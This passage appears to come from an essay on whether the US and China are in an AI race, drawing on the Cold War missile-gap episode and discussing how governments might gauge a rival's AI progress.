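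China may be less eager to win than Americans fear, but it may also be less worried about losing control than treaty supporters hope. If Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence is close, they have little reason to race for it, which supports the case for optimism, but they also have little reason to accept burdensome limits to prevent it. In the earlier tables, a government that saw only a 5 per cent risk preferred to build regardless of what its rival did.

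### The same mistake with a different weapon

The lesson of the missile gap applies to more than missiles. In the mid-1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, but it built fewer than a hundred of the type that most worried them. Soviet officials made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. In each case, a government knew little about a secretive rival, feared the consequences of being behind, and judged what the rival would do by what it could do. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* applied the comparison to AI soon after the release of GPT-4, and warned that belief in a race could by itself lead companies to neglect safety.

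The harm done by wrongly assuming that a rival is racing depends on the technology. Building unnecessary missiles wasted money and made crises more dangerous, but someone still had to decide to launch them. If training advanced AI is dangerous in itself, racing against a rival that is not racing creates that danger needlessly. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the United States published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

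AI also makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. Once satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites, analysts could count the missiles, and a missile that could reach Washington had few peaceful uses. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even an exact count would not reveal a rival's intentions, because a data centre that runs shopping assistants for Alibaba looks much like one that trains a superintelligence. A government also has to interpret the claims of companies that may exaggerate their ambitions to attract investors, just as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile production.

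American observers have already both overestimated and underestimated China's progress in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate it. But Harvard International Review put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones in 2023, and Zhang writes that Washington long assumed its lead would be substantial and durable. Anyone who relied on that lead has been surprised, much as Americans were when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

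*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that any government running such a project should devote serious intelligence resources to finding out how far China has got. The government could measure how much electricity Chinese data centres use, estimate how many chips smugglers bring in, and track the most important companies and researchers. These methods would be better at detecting a large build-up than at revealing its purpose.

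A sudden stop in publishing might reveal more. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, which they were. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their models and papers while the state took control of their chips, that would be a much stronger sign of a race than anything China has done in public so far. But a company might also stop publishing because it wanted to charge for its best work, as most leading American companies already do.
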